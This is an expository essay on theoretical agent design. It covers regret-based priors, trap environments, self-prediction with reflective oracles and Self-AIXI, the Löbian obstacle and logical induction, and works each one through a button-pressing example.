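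In Kosoy's version, π is the best policy for ξ, slightly perturbed so that the agent occasionally departs from the best action. A further parameter, θ, sets the size of the perturbation. Kosoy suggests something like a softmax rule, which weights actions by the exponential of their expected utility, as Levine's remedy does. If regret stays low under such a policy, the environment tolerates some errors or random experiments. Such a perturbation also makes the policy change smoothly with the prior, so if there are finitely many environments, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the equation has a solution.

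### Two solutions for one button

Without the perturbation, the equation is easy to solve for the single choice of whether to press the button. If β = 0.1, every 10 points of regret divide an environment's weight by about 2.7.

Suppose first that the agent leaves the button alone. Its regret is 10 in A and 0 in B, so the weights are 0.8 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.294 for A and 0.2 for B. The probability of A falls to 0.294/0.494, or about 0.6. Pressing is now worth about −34.5, so leaving the button alone is the best policy, and the solution is consistent.

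Suppose instead that the agent presses. Its regret is 0 in A and 100 in B. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.000009, so the probability of B falls to about 0.00001. Pressing is now worth almost 10, and this solution is consistent too. The same assumption can support opposite beliefs and opposite actions, much as a conformist can make opposite forecasts come true. (In a third solution the agent is exactly indifferent and presses about 17% of the time, but a small push in either direction would lead it to one of the other two.)

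Pressing is the better choice only if A is more than ten times as likely as B. An agent that presses considers A 4 × exp(100β) times as likely as B, and this ratio exceeds 10 only if β is above ln(2.5)/100, or about 0.0092.

| β | Probability of A if the agent leaves the button alone | Probability of A if it presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | no solution |
| 0.005 | 0.79 | no solution |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
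| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99999 |

Making the trap worse makes the reckless solution easier to reach. If pressing in B led to a loss of 10,000, the agent should need much stronger evidence before pressing, but the reckless solution would appear at a β of only about 0.0006. This is because the required odds grow in proportion to the loss, while the penalty on B grows exponentially with it. The perturbation can also eliminate the cautious solution. If it makes the agent press by accident one time in a hundred, even a cautious agent has an average regret of 100 in this version of B. At β = 0.1, the agent then becomes almost certain that it is in A, so it presses deliberately.

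Kosoy describes the equation as a cooperative game in which one player picks the environment, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret. She suggests that one might keep only the efficient equilibria, which the players could not improve on together. For the button at β = 0.1, this seems to favour pressing, because expected regret is about 0.001 in the solution where the agent presses and about 6 in the one where it leaves the button alone. Under the original prior, however, expected regret is 20 for pressing and 8 for leaving the button alone, so the test favours the policy that the agent had good reason to reject.

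Another way to choose a solution came up in an argument about nuclear war. A critic in the same discussion imagined an agent that gives a 5% probability to an environment in which starting a nuclear war is a good idea, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Some learning algorithms pick an environment at random according to the agent's beliefs, and the agent then acts as if that environment were the true one. Such an agent would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each round of learning. Kosoy answered that an agent with the right kind of optimism would presumably drop the pro-war hypothesis, because its initial policy is to avoid war, and that policy has high regret only if war is good.

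This amounts to starting with the original prior's policy and adjusting the beliefs to fit it. In the button example, this leads to the cautious solution, but the equation alone doesn't require this starting point. Suppose pressing the button stands for starting the war, and the original prior gives only 5% probability to A, where pressing is good. Pressing is then a consistent solution whenever β is above about 0.053. An agent with β = 0.1 could settle on starting the war and be more than 99.9% confident that this was the right choice.

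### Reasons to expect success

The critic called Kosoy's equation a hack. An agent that uses it assumes that its environment is favourable in general, rather than in the particular ways our knowledge of the world gives us reason to expect. The critic compared this to assuming that things somehow end up lower than one would guess, without having a theory of gravity.

The objection identifies what goes wrong with the button. The equation penalizes B because B would be bad for an agent that presses, a reason that has nothing to do with how the button works. Any grounds for thinking the button safe would hold whether or not the agent meant to press it.

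Instead of the general assumption, the critic listed facts about our universe that make many traps avoidable. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally. The predictable effects of an action usually stay near it, and most of them dissipate after a while, for instance into heat. The critic argued that the butterfly effect helps here, because it makes many distant effects unpredictable, so an agent can treat them as noise. Some effects last longer but become statistical. An earthquake, for example, leaves some lost production and damaged health, and a long-term planner can mostly ignore the other details. Large things often resemble small ones, as a nation resembles a city, so people can study the small ones as models.

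When a small change has large and predictable effects, as in a computer, someone has often built the system and maintains it, so at least some people can understand it. Neighbours with similar interests will also mostly help an agent, and parents make their children's surroundings safe. If an agent has many copies, they can try different strategies, and those that succeed can take over the resources of those that fail. An agent's maker also gave it its program and prior because the maker expected them to work. Evolution played a similar part for people, since many sets of genes arose and those that led to survival persisted.

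Two of these facts are enough to turn a trap into an experiment whose risk the agent can accept. Suppose the agent has 1,000 rooms, each with a button and the same payoffs as in the original example.

1. The laws of nature are the same in every room, so either all the buttons are safe or all of them are traps.
2. Effects are local, so a trap ruins only the room it is in.
3. The agent presses one button and watches what happens.
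4. If it is in A, it earns 10, presses the other 999 buttons and earns 10,000 in all. Its regret is zero.
5. If it is in B, it loses 100 and leaves the other buttons alone. Its regret is 100, or 0.1 per room.

So the agent can conclude that its regret will be at most 0.1 per room, whichever environment it is in. The plan is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 100 = 7,980 on average. The agent is now confident that it will do well, but until it presses the first button, its probability that the buttons are safe, as they are in A, stays at 0.8. It also knows that its conclusion depends on a trap ruining only one room. If a trap would ruin all 1,000, the agent would lose 100,000 from one press in B, and it should not press any button.

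The argument from a competent maker works with a single button if the agent knows something about the maker. Suppose the maker has studied buttons of this kind and gives the agent a default action that is right 95% of the time in either environment. If the default is to press, the odds in favour of A rise from 4 to 4 × 0.95/0.05 = 76, and pressing is worth about 8.6. If the default is not to press, the odds fall to about 0.2 and the agent doesn't press. Before it looks up its default, the agent can therefore predict with 95% confidence that its regret will be zero. This figure depends on the maker's skill, so it doesn't apply to dangers the maker knew nothing about. Evolution, for example, could not have prepared people for nuclear weapons.

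### What Kosoy and the critic agree on

Kosoy found these principles reasonable overall. She replied that locality, dissipation and helpful neighbours are special cases of a broader condition, which is that people as a whole can reverse the effects of what they do as long as they don't push the environment too hard towards some goal. Physics does not strictly allow this, because entropy increases, but an environment with a reliable long-term source of usable energy, such as the sun, may be reversible for practical purposes. She also saw the maker's knowledge as the idea behind her own work on agents that sometimes hand control to a human adviser and learn from him which actions are safe. She thought the point about computers and other designed systems might cover some irreversible cases, but she didn't know how to state it formally or whether it was justified.

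Kosoy and the critic both think that an agent's success in our world needs an explanation, though neither claimed to have a finished theory. The critic conceded that Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't explain why some simple prior does well here, though evolution's search through many priors would explain how animals came to have such a prior. Kosoy said we should expect evolution to produce a prior that is simple, gives a high probability to the true environment and is approximately learnable.

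The critic wanted to build an agent that maximizes expected utility under a well-chosen prior, and would not trust an agent whose guarantees hold only in environments it can explore safely, because our world probably isn't one of them. Kosoy instead wanted the definition of intelligence to include a guarantee, so that an agent's success is more than luck. The results about unlucky priors support her view that a Bayesian agent with an arbitrary prior is not enough. But the button example shows that assuming low regret can be as arbitrary as a bad prior, and the critic's facts are a better place to start.

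### Exploring one layer at a time

Kosoy's most specific suggestion about how the world might be favourable is that agents can explore it in layers. She pictures a series of learning processes, from evolution to humanity to individuals and small groups. Each inherits what the previous one learned and pursues its goals more forcefully. The rate at which the first process falls into traps must be at most ε₀, low enough for it to run for a long time T₀ with little danger (ε₀ × T₀ is much less than 1). What it observes in that time must then be enough for the second process to run with a similarly low rate ε₁, and so on. For example, if the first process has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year, it can explore for 10,000 years at a total risk of about 1%.

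The critic objected that most species have gone extinct, that people can't prevent nuclear war by trial and error, and that they dealt with CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, by using scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with. Kosoy replied that learning in her sense includes reasoning from what earlier generations found out, and that people already know enough to avoid nuclear war without experiencing one. She noted that people acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was visible, so the case is little evidence about dangers that they must handle correctly the first time.

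Her deeper doubt about the layers is that saying people will always know enough to avoid a trap by the time they reach it may add nothing to the assumption that their prior is learnable. The idea that some simple starting policy avoids all traps has a similar problem. For any learnable class of environments, the learning algorithm itself can serve as the starting policy, so the condition rules out no learnable class unless the starting policy must also be, for example, easy to compute.

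Kosoy later made the idea more concrete as an "expanding safety envelope". The designer labels some actions in each possible environment as safe, which roughly means that they sacrifice nothing in the long run. The agent experiments only with actions that are safe in every environment it still considers possible. What it learns may rule out some environments and so make more actions safe, and the agent then repeats the process with the larger set. It may still get stuck before it finds a good policy. But a computer can check in advance whether this will happen if the number of environments and states is modest, whereas checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is computationally intractable in general. Kosoy sums up the approach as optimism about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss.

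For the button, adding one harmless experiment is enough. Suppose the agent can inspect the wiring, at a loss of 1, to learn whether the button is a trap. If it inspects first and presses only when the button is safe, it earns 9 in A and loses 1 in B. Its regret is 1 in both, so the agent can now work out for itself that "your regret will be at most 1" is true, which no policy could guarantee before. Kosoy's fixed-point prior also allows this policy, and leaves the probability of A at 0.8 because the regret is the same in both environments. But if β is above about 0.032, the prior still allows the agent to press the button without inspecting the wiring.

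## How can an agent predict its own behaviour from a model of itself?

The agent that inspects the wiring can work out that its regret will be at most 1. It could also predict its own actions if a designer gave it the right premises, such as its own program, a record of its past actions and a list of hypotheses about how it chooses. It could then revise the prediction as the record grows, which is harder if the designer only tells it what it will do.

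The Bayesian way to do this is to start from the agent's weights v(π) over its own policies and let it learn from what it does. Whenever it acts, it raises the weights of the policies that made the action likely:

v(π | h, a) = v(π | h) × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

Here ζ(a | h) is the average of π(a | h) over all the policies, weighted by their current weights. It is the agent's forecast of its own action after history h, so it serves as the self-model. If the agent's actual policy has a positive weight, these forecasts become accurate in the long run, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Economists call the positive-weight condition a grain of truth, a term that dates back to 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

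### Missing from one's own list

A designer might try to make sure of the grain of truth by giving a positive weight to every computable policy, meaning every policy that some program can carry out. The trouble is that no program can then compute the forecast ζ:

1. Suppose that a program could compute ζ. Someone could then write a contrary policy that computes ζ at every step and takes whichever of two actions ζ makes less likely.
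2. The contrary policy is computable, so it is on the list with some weight, say 1/1,000.
3. ζ gives each of its actions a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first ten together at most 1/1,024.
4. But ζ is an average in which the contrary policy has a weight of 1/1,000, so it must give those ten actions at least 1/1,000. This is a contradiction.

An agent that uses ζ to decide what to do is therefore generally not computable either, so it is missing from its own list. A more powerful computer doesn't solve this by itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) points out that the same problem returns if we give every program a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, because the best predictor of everything computable with the device is not itself computable with it.

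Some short lists of policies do contain the agent that uses them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever the agent believes about which of these policies its opponent follows, its best reply is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be on the list.

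Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing policy can fail to solve the problem when two agents model each other. Adding a policy to one agent's list changes that agent's forecasts and therefore its best policy, which may be missing from the other agent's list. The designer needs to start with a list that is a fixed point of this process.

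### An oracle that may toss a coin

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that makes such a list possible. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in 2015. It answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult the oracle themselves. Each question names a program, a history and a threshold p, and asks whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. For a program that always finishes, the oracle follows three rules:

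- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can contain a copy of its own code, so it can query an oracle about its own behaviour. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it is more likely than not to press a button, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program presses the button with probability 1 − x.

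1. If the program pressed with a probability above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes. The program would then never press.
2. If it pressed with a probability below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no. The program would then always press.
3. So it presses with a probability of exactly 1/2, where the oracle may randomize. Since 1 − x = 1/2, the oracle answers yes half the time.

Unlike the contrarian, which reacted to an exact number, this program reacts to the oracle's yes-or-no answer about a threshold. It can use the oracle to estimate its own probability of pressing as closely as it likes, but when the threshold equals that probability, the answer is random. If it asks about a threshold of 0.3, for example, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, and the program presses with probability 0.3.

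The oracle must also handle programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It then uses this number consistently, so the probabilities it assigns to each program's outputs add up to 1.

A conformist program takes whichever action the oracle reports as more likely. The rules allow its probability of pressing to be 0, 1/2 or 1, so different reflective oracles can give different correct answers about the same program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know about. The oracle thus determines which of several true forecasts is given, a choice that an adviser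 could otherwise make, and nothing in its definition favours the forecast that is best for the agent.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for finding one, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein supply a method. Their program answers the first few questions to limited precision, and runs the programs in those questions for a limited time to look for inconsistencies. It then moves on to more questions and finer precision, and backtracks when it gets stuck. Its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are. The oracle is still much weaker than a device that could determine whether any given program will ever stop, because its random answers obscure the information needed for that.

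They also prove that a Bayesian mixture of all the environments computable with a reflective oracle is itself one of those environments. The corresponding class of policies contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents that use such mixtures, so these agents' own policies are among those they consider. A grain of truth doesn't prevent Bayesian paranoia, though, so such an agent may still never learn to act well. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove a stronger guarantee for agents that use Thompson sampling, which means acting on a randomly picked environment, as in the argument about nuclear war. In an unknown environment, a group of such agents comes to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain much by changing only its own policy.

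Leike and Taylor are also two of the 2025 paper's four authors. It acknowledges that the earlier paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. In that problem, Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game but not each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues give a proof for this case.

### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues use the self-model ζ to replace most of AIXI's planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has weights w over environments and weights v over its own policies. On each turn it does the following:

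1. For each available action, it calculates how much reward to expect if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts.
2. It takes the action with the highest value.
3. It updates v on the action it took, and w on what it then observes.

Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI chooses only its present action and uses ζ to predict its later ones. Its choice is at least as good as the behaviour ζ predicted. As the record grows, ζ comes to predict these improvements, and the next choice can build on them. Catt and colleagues tested simplified versions of both agents in five environments. Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three and equally well in the other two.

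They also prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. On average, the value of its policy approaches the highest value any policy could have, judged by its own beliefs about the environment. The theorem makes three assumptions. The true environment must have a positive weight in w, and Self-AIXI's own policy must have a positive weight in v. The third assumption, which they call "sensible off-policy", limits how far the agent would fall short of the best policy after actions it doesn't take, compared with after actions it does take. They leave the choice of a suitable class of policies to later work, and only conjecture that the third assumption holds outside some exotic cases.

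Wyeth and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which deals with the second assumption. The third assumption still matters, as the example of the project worth 10 if finished and −4 if abandoned shows. Suppose Self-AIXI gets the same offer every week and considers each week separately. It thinks it may be a reliable agent that finishes every project it starts, or an unreliable one that finishes one in five. In fact it would always finish, because finishing is the better action once it has started.

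If the agent assigns probability 0.125 to being "reliable", it forecasts a 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3 chance of finishing. This exceeds the 2/7 needed to make starting worthwhile, so it starts and then finishes. Its forecast rises to 0.53 after it finishes one project, 0.83 after two and 0.96 after three.

If the weight is 0.1, the forecast is 0.28 and starting is worth −0.08. The agent doesn't start, so it never sees itself finish. If its self-model treats starting and finishing as separate traits, nothing in its record is a reason to change the forecast, and it turns down a gain of 10 every week. Its true policy has a positive weight, and its forecast that it won't start is always right. Its mistake is in forecasting what it would do after an action that it never takes. The proof measures the shortfall by the agent's own forecasts, and on that measure the third assumption rules this case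 out, but the example doesn't seem unusual.

An announcement can help here. Suppose a friend tells Self-AIXI, "If you start this week, you will finish." Self-AIXI conditions v on this, so its forecast for the week rises to 1 and it starts. After it finishes, its forecast for the following week is about 0.49, so it continues without another announcement. AIXI would have started in the first week without being told.

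The claim "You will start this week" works less well. It doesn't change how Self-AIXI values the two actions, so Self-AIXI still declines. But conditioning on the claim has removed every policy that declines, so the next update of v divides zero by zero. A false claim about later behaviour can also do lasting damage. If it rules out the agent's true policy, that policy's weight falls to zero and no later evidence can restore it.

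Self-AIXI also can't store what it learns from being told "your regret will be at most 1". After conditioning on this statement, the agent with the button gave probability 0.8 to pressing in A and 0.2 to not pressing in B. Self-AIXI's two separate sets of weights can record that A and pressing each have probability 0.8, but not that the agent presses in A and doesn't press in B. Self-AIXI therefore still values pressing at −12.

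### One model for the agent and its world

To keep such links, the agent needs a single model that predicts its actions and observations together. The simplest way to build one is to treat the history of actions and observations as one sequence and use Solomonoff's mixture, the same weighting of programs by length that AIXI applies to environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this design under the name joint AIXI. Programs that predicted the agent's past actions well gain weight, which changes the observations the agent expects, so the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

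Joint AIXI may fail to learn a very simple environment in which each observation copies the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, its model never settles into confidently predicting the copy. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are. No program could produce the sequences that cause the failure, and joint AIXI might never choose one. But its policy is not computable either, so the policy lies outside the agent's own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about the agent's actions, so they assume the worst.

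Part of the problem is that Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales these probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, including the one that copies. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

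Kusum, whom Wyeth mentored on the project, shows that a mixture built with a reflective oracle doesn't have this difficulty. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that says "copy" wherever the pattern applies and borrows the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no guarantee that such a hypothesis is on its list, but with a reflective oracle it is. If ν is this hypothesis and ξ is the predictor, then for every sequence σ

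ξ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K − C) × ν(σ)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν from ξ's forecasts, and C is a constant. Suppose that K + C is 20. The predictor can then give the correct copy a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, whatever the rest of the sequence is. An agent with such a predictor can learn how its environment responds even if its own actions follow no pattern. Kusum extends the result to hypotheses that only put limits on the probability of the next symbol.

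Meulemans and colleagues use the joint model as the basis for a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict. They call the agent and its environment together a universe, and represent it as a probability distribution λ over histories, with an agent part, λ(a | h), and an environment part, λ(e | h, a). The agent assigns a weight to each possible universe and updates the weights using both its own actions and its observations. The weighted average, ρ, gives the agent a self-model, ρ(a | h), and a forecast of the world, ρ(e | h, a).

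Two main kinds of agent can be built from ρ, a model of both the world and the agent itself. The first plans all its future actions, using ρ(e | h, a) to predict what it will observe (e) after each action (a), given the history so far (h). It ignores ρ's predictions of its own actions, and the resulting policy is called an "embedded best response". The second, like Self-AIXI, chooses the best present action and uses ρ to predict its later ones. The planning agent is well defined only if ρ gives every action a positive probability. If ρ also contains a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent, its predictions of both the world and the agent become accurate.

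If the prior is a product of separate weights for policies and environments, these agents behave exactly like their older counterparts. Anything new therefore comes from links between the two. For a universe made up of policy π and environment μ, Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by

log [ w(π, μ) / (w(π) × w(μ)) ]

where w(π) and w(μ) are the total weights of the policy and the environment. The average of this quantity is zero for a product prior. For the agent that has conditioned on "your regret will be at most 1", it is about 0.72 bits.

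Links like this arise if the environment contains other agents with the same maker, or agents that found similar solutions to similar problems. A preference for short programs also favours these links, because a program can use one description for two identical agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always contains some link between policy and environment.

They work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the opponent's policy is a random draw from the same prior. Each considers only the current round. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly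 drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The agents defect until

α > m / (1 + m)

and then cooperate forever. At this point, each agent considers it more likely than not that its opponent is a copy, so its own cooperation is strong enough evidence that the other will cooperate too.

Suppose m is 0.05 + 0.95/2^k after k rounds of defection. With α = 0.1, the agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth. With α = 0.04, they defect forever, because m never falls low enough. In both cases each agent learns to predict itself and its opponent correctly, so their eventual behaviour depends on how likely they initially thought it was that they were playing a copy.

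A causal decision theorist would object that defecting yields 1 more in every round, whatever the opponent does. The agents' records can't settle this, because the two always act alike and so they never observe what happens when one defects alone. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind, given a grain of truth, converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs are nearly right about what will happen, but they may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The self-model that kept Self-AIXI from starting its project had the same weakness.

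Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for treating actions as evidence. Doing so allows new ways to cooperate, and it fits current machine-learning models, which predict what follows an action without separating cause from correlation. The second reason is more about convenience than about which theory is right.

They also prove that their agents can have a grain of truth, either with reflective oracles or with a new construction, the "reflective universal inductor". This is a predictor that can consistently consider universes containing agents that use the same predictor. All of these constructions are far beyond what any real computer could carry out.

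### Misreading one's own record

If an agent considers only a limited list of hypotheses about itself, the true one may not be on the list. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack model a person who stubbornly underestimates how much undesirable motives drive his behaviour. He attributes it to other considerations and changes his beliefs about those instead.

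In a simplified version of their idea, a man decides each day how many biscuits to eat. The pleasure of one more biscuit is 10 − x when he has eaten x, and each biscuit does him harm c later, where the true value of c is 10. He gives later harm only half the weight of present pleasure, so he stops when 10 − x = 0.5 × c, but he is convinced that the weight is 0.8.

1. At first he has the right impression of the harm, so he eats 5 biscuits.
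2. Later he remembers how many he ate but not why. Someone who gave harm a weight of 0.8 would stop at 5 only if c were 5/0.8 = 6.25, so he concludes that biscuits are less harmful than they are.
3. The next time, he averages this figure with a fresh impression of 10, gets about 8.1 and eats 5.9 biscuits.
4. His record now suggests that the harm is only about 5.1, so he eats more again.

The process settles at about 6.4 biscuits a day, with a record that implies a harm of about 4.5. Someone equally impatient who understood himself would stay at 5. Yet the man predicts his own behaviour correctly, because 10 − 0.8 × 4.5 is also about 6.4. His mistake about himself has led him to a mistake about how harmful biscuits are. If an adviser told him "you will eat about six biscuits", the adviser would be right and the man would agree, but neither would notice this mistake.

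The mistake shows up when circumstances change. Suppose someone introduces a fine of 2 per biscuit, payable later. The man expects to cut down by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 biscuits, but he cuts down by only 0.5 × 2 = 1. He could work out from this how much weight he really gives the future, if 0.5 were among the values he was willing to consider.

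## Can an agent prove that it will do well?

A self-model can be wrong, so a designer might want the agent to prove, rather than just forecast, that its later decisions will be good. But most of those decisions will rest on proofs that the agent hasn't found yet, and there are strict limits on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

### Leaving the button until Tuesday

Suppose the agent gets the button's wiring diagram on Monday and can work out from it whether the button is a trap, but the calculation will take until Tuesday. On Monday it can either leave the button for its later self or lock it for good, which is worth 0. This choice is easy for an ordinary Bayesian agent. It gives probability 0.8 to the button being safe and expects its later self to press it only if it is safe, so leaving the button is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

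Now suppose that the agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action won't lead to its pressing a trap. Locking the button passes this test easily. Let S be the statement "the button is safe". The agent reasons about leaving the button as follows:

1. On Tuesday it will follow the same rule, so it will press only if it has found a proof of S in T. It knows its own program, so it can prove this on Monday.
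2. What it needs to prove is "if I press on Tuesday, S is true".
3. To get there, it also has to prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the five-and-ten problem, it can prove this only if it can prove S itself.
5. Proving S is the calculation it hasn't done yet. So it locks the button and gives up a prospect worth 8.

The agent could avoid this by doing Tuesday's calculation on Monday, but then it would have no later decision left to trust. Even if the agent proved that the button is a trap, it would also have to show that T cannot prove the opposite, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

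Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem for agents that build other agents. They wanted an agent that would approve of building a successor very like itself, which would approve of building another, and so on, like tiles on a floor. An agent's own later self is one such successor. They named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They also proposed the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which requires a theory of trust to let an agent trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

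### Granting the trust as an axiom

The designer could give the agent the missing premise by adding to T, for every statement P, the axiom "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". But if "proof" means a proof in the enlarged system, then by Löb's theorem that system proves every P, including both "the button is safe" and "the button is a trap". The agent will then press any button, whether or not it is safe.

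It is much safer if "proof" means a proof in the original T. Call the enlarged system T′. If everything T proves is true, so is everything T′ proves. An agent that uses T′ on Monday can leave the button to a later self that uses T, but not to one that also uses T′. The designer can add more levels in the same way, but the agent uses up one each time it defers to a later self, so with three added levels it can defer three times.

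An endless series of systems T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on would solve this, with each system proving that the next is sound, meaning that everything the next one proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a series, because no system has to prove its own soundness. But the series has a flaw, which *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains.

Suppose an agent has a safe button that it must press on some day, though it doesn't matter which. Every day it looks for a proof that it will press the button on a later day. If it finds one, it waits, and otherwise it presses. On day i it uses the system Tᵢ, and reasons like this:

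1. Tomorrow I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I wait, that will be because the next system proves that I press it on a still later day.
3. Everything the next system proves is true.
4. So I will press the button after today in either case.
5. I can therefore wait today.

The agent finds the same proof every day, so it never presses the button. Step 3 fails because the next system proves a false statement, that the agent will press the button later. Steps 1 and 2 correctly describe the agent's program, and steps 4 and 5 follow from the earlier steps.

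Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the general result, which Yudkowsky calls the Procrastination Theorem. If the systems in an infinite series of this kind include Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, then they have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" that you can't reach by counting up from zero. A system in the series may still be consistent, but in its models the agent presses the button on a day whose number is one of the extra ones.

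A contributor to an online discussion, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, blames step 4 instead, because it is an inductive argument without a base case. Each day's claim depends on the next day's, and the agent never presses. This explains well why the agent's trust is misplaced. But an agent that accepts step 3 as an axiom can validly infer step 4, so checking its logic won't reveal the mistake.

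The same contributor points out that the agent will press the button if every chain of successors ends. With a deadline on day 10, for example, the agent can't prove on that day that it will press later, so it presses, and its proofs on the first nine days turn out to be true. A finite stock of levels works for the same reason. Fallenstein also devised a partial solution called parametric polymorphism, which relies on an agent and its successor writing their proofs at different times.

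Rewarding the agent for pressing early would work here, but sometimes there is a real gain from waiting. Suppose pressing on day n pays 10 − 10/(n + 1), which is 5 on the first day and 9 on the ninth. Each day, the agent does better by waiting, provided that it eventually presses. An agent that always trusts its successors to press waits forever and gets nothing, while an agent that can't prove anything about them presses on the first day and gets 5.

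### Probability instead of proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that acts on high probabilities may therefore be able to trust itself where an agent that acts on proofs cannot. The probabilistic agent still needs sensible probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, which are hard to assign for some statements, such as the engineer's remark that the button is safe if and only if the agent doesn't believe that it is.

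Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a scheme for this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft paper from 2013. For any statement φ and any fractions a and b, they require that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The agent then knows each of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Christiano and his co-authors used a generalization of Brouwer's theorem to prove that coherent probabilities with this property exist. The agent needs the small remaining uncertainty to accept the engineer's remark without contradicting itself.

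This guarantees that a certain kind of self-knowledge is consistent. It doesn't give a practical way to calculate the probabilities, and it concerns what the agent believes now, not what it will believe later. It doesn't prevent procrastination either. The agent can be certain that it will press the button on some day while giving each day a probability of zero, because the scheme requires coherence only for finite combinations of statements. Agents that use reflective oracles can procrastinate too.

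Logical induction deals directly with later beliefs. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one hasn't had time to prove or refute. The probabilities change from day to day as the computation continues. The usual test of a Bayesian's beliefs is whether a bookmaker could sell it a Dutch book, a set of bets that the Bayesian finds acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. Demski and colleagues note that this test assumes the bookmaker knows only what the agent knows. It is unfair to an agent with limited computing time, since a bookmaker who has done the calculation can always win. Logical induction requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit. Roughly, no betting strategy that an efficient program can carry out may win unlimited amounts from the agent while risking only a limited amount.

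One consequence is the self-trust theorem. If Pₙ is the agent's probability on day n, and m is a later day, then approximately

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

In words, if the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p. This principle is enough to handle the wiring diagram example. Pressing the button has a positive expected value if the probability that it is safe is above 10/11 (about 0.91). Suppose the agent will press on Tuesday only if its probability for "safe" is then above 0.95. On Monday it can reason that, if its probability does exceed 0.95, the button is safe with a probability of at least about 0.95, so pressing is worth at least about 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. The agent can therefore leave the button until Tuesday without doing Tuesday's work in advance.

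The theorem's guarantee is only approximate. The error shrinks to zero as n grows, but the theorem doesn't bound it on any particular Monday, and Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only what the agent will believe, not whether it will use those beliefs well.

### Deferring to one's later opinions

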